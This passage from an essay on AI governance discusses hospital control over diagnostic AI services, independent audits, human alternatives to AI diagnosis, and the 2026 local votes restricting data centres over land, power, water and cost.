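An independent audit would be more informative about privacy, but the company should not make the final decision on who does it or what they may publish. The hospital could choose the auditor and suspend the service after a bad result, which would give the audit some of the force that METR's work lacks.

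Local control does more to make an AI service legitimate than to persuade people to accept it. A hospital board could decide which images leave the building, how the company may use them, and when to switch the service off. But the board has these powers in practice only if the hospital can manage without the company, as the dispute over Palantir showed. The board can also decide which systems the hospital buys, but it cannot consent to their use on a patient's behalf.

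Having several suppliers helps people who object to one company, but only if the products are really different. Two diagnostic services with different names may both run on the same company's model, so a patient who switches to avoid that company may still be using its model. A second AI supplier also does not help someone who wants a person to look at her scan.

A human alternative meets both objections. It also makes the hard cases easier, because a court or health ministry can then require a test without requiring the patient to use the AI. But the alternative has to be usable. If the AI answers today and the doctor can't see the patient for four months, the patient has a choice only if her condition can wait. If the doctor relies on the same AI, she is still getting the AI's answer, through the doctor. Human appointments are expensive, and a poor health service may not be able to offer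 them to everyone who asks, but it could give priority to patients for whom a delay would be dangerous.

### Data centres and the costs of AI

Opposition to AI projects may have little to do with who runs them. Many of the measures in the near-unanimous votes against data centres in November 2026 concerned land, power, water and money, so the results may not reflect voters' opinion of the AI industry. Bonatesta counts five full bans and twelve partial ones among the approved measures. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that takes up over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts or needs over half a million gallons of water daily, whether or not it is a data centre and however trusted its owner is.

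Monterey Park, a Californian city of about 60,000 people, voted in June to ban data centres, with 86 per cent in favour. An investment firm had proposed a data centre that would have used three times as much electricity as the whole city and stood less than 500 feet from the nearest home. Residents objected to noise, air pollution and higher electricity rates, according to Governing's *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection of Data Centers* (2026). The industry's trade group replied that the city would lose jobs, investment and tax revenue.

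Some people also distrusted the developers. One campaigner was pleased that future councils could not overturn the ban, even if developers paid for the campaigns of friendlier candidates. In Perry, Ohio, voters required developers of very large data centres to provide financial guarantees in return for certain tax incentives, which suggests that they did not want to rely on promises. But the requirement applies to every such developer, whatever its reputation.

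A resident who trusts AI companies completely could still vote against a data centre. In the threshold rule, p is 1 and the local cost C is greater than the local benefit B. She can go on using a chatbot that runs in another town, so she loses almost nothing by voting no unless most other towns also refuse. If they do, AI services could become scarcer or more expensive for everyone, including people who had no vote. Amodei expected collective decisions of this kind to hold technology back. Better public understanding of AI would not necessarily change them, but quieter equipment, a site further from homes or a developer that paid for its own power supply might.
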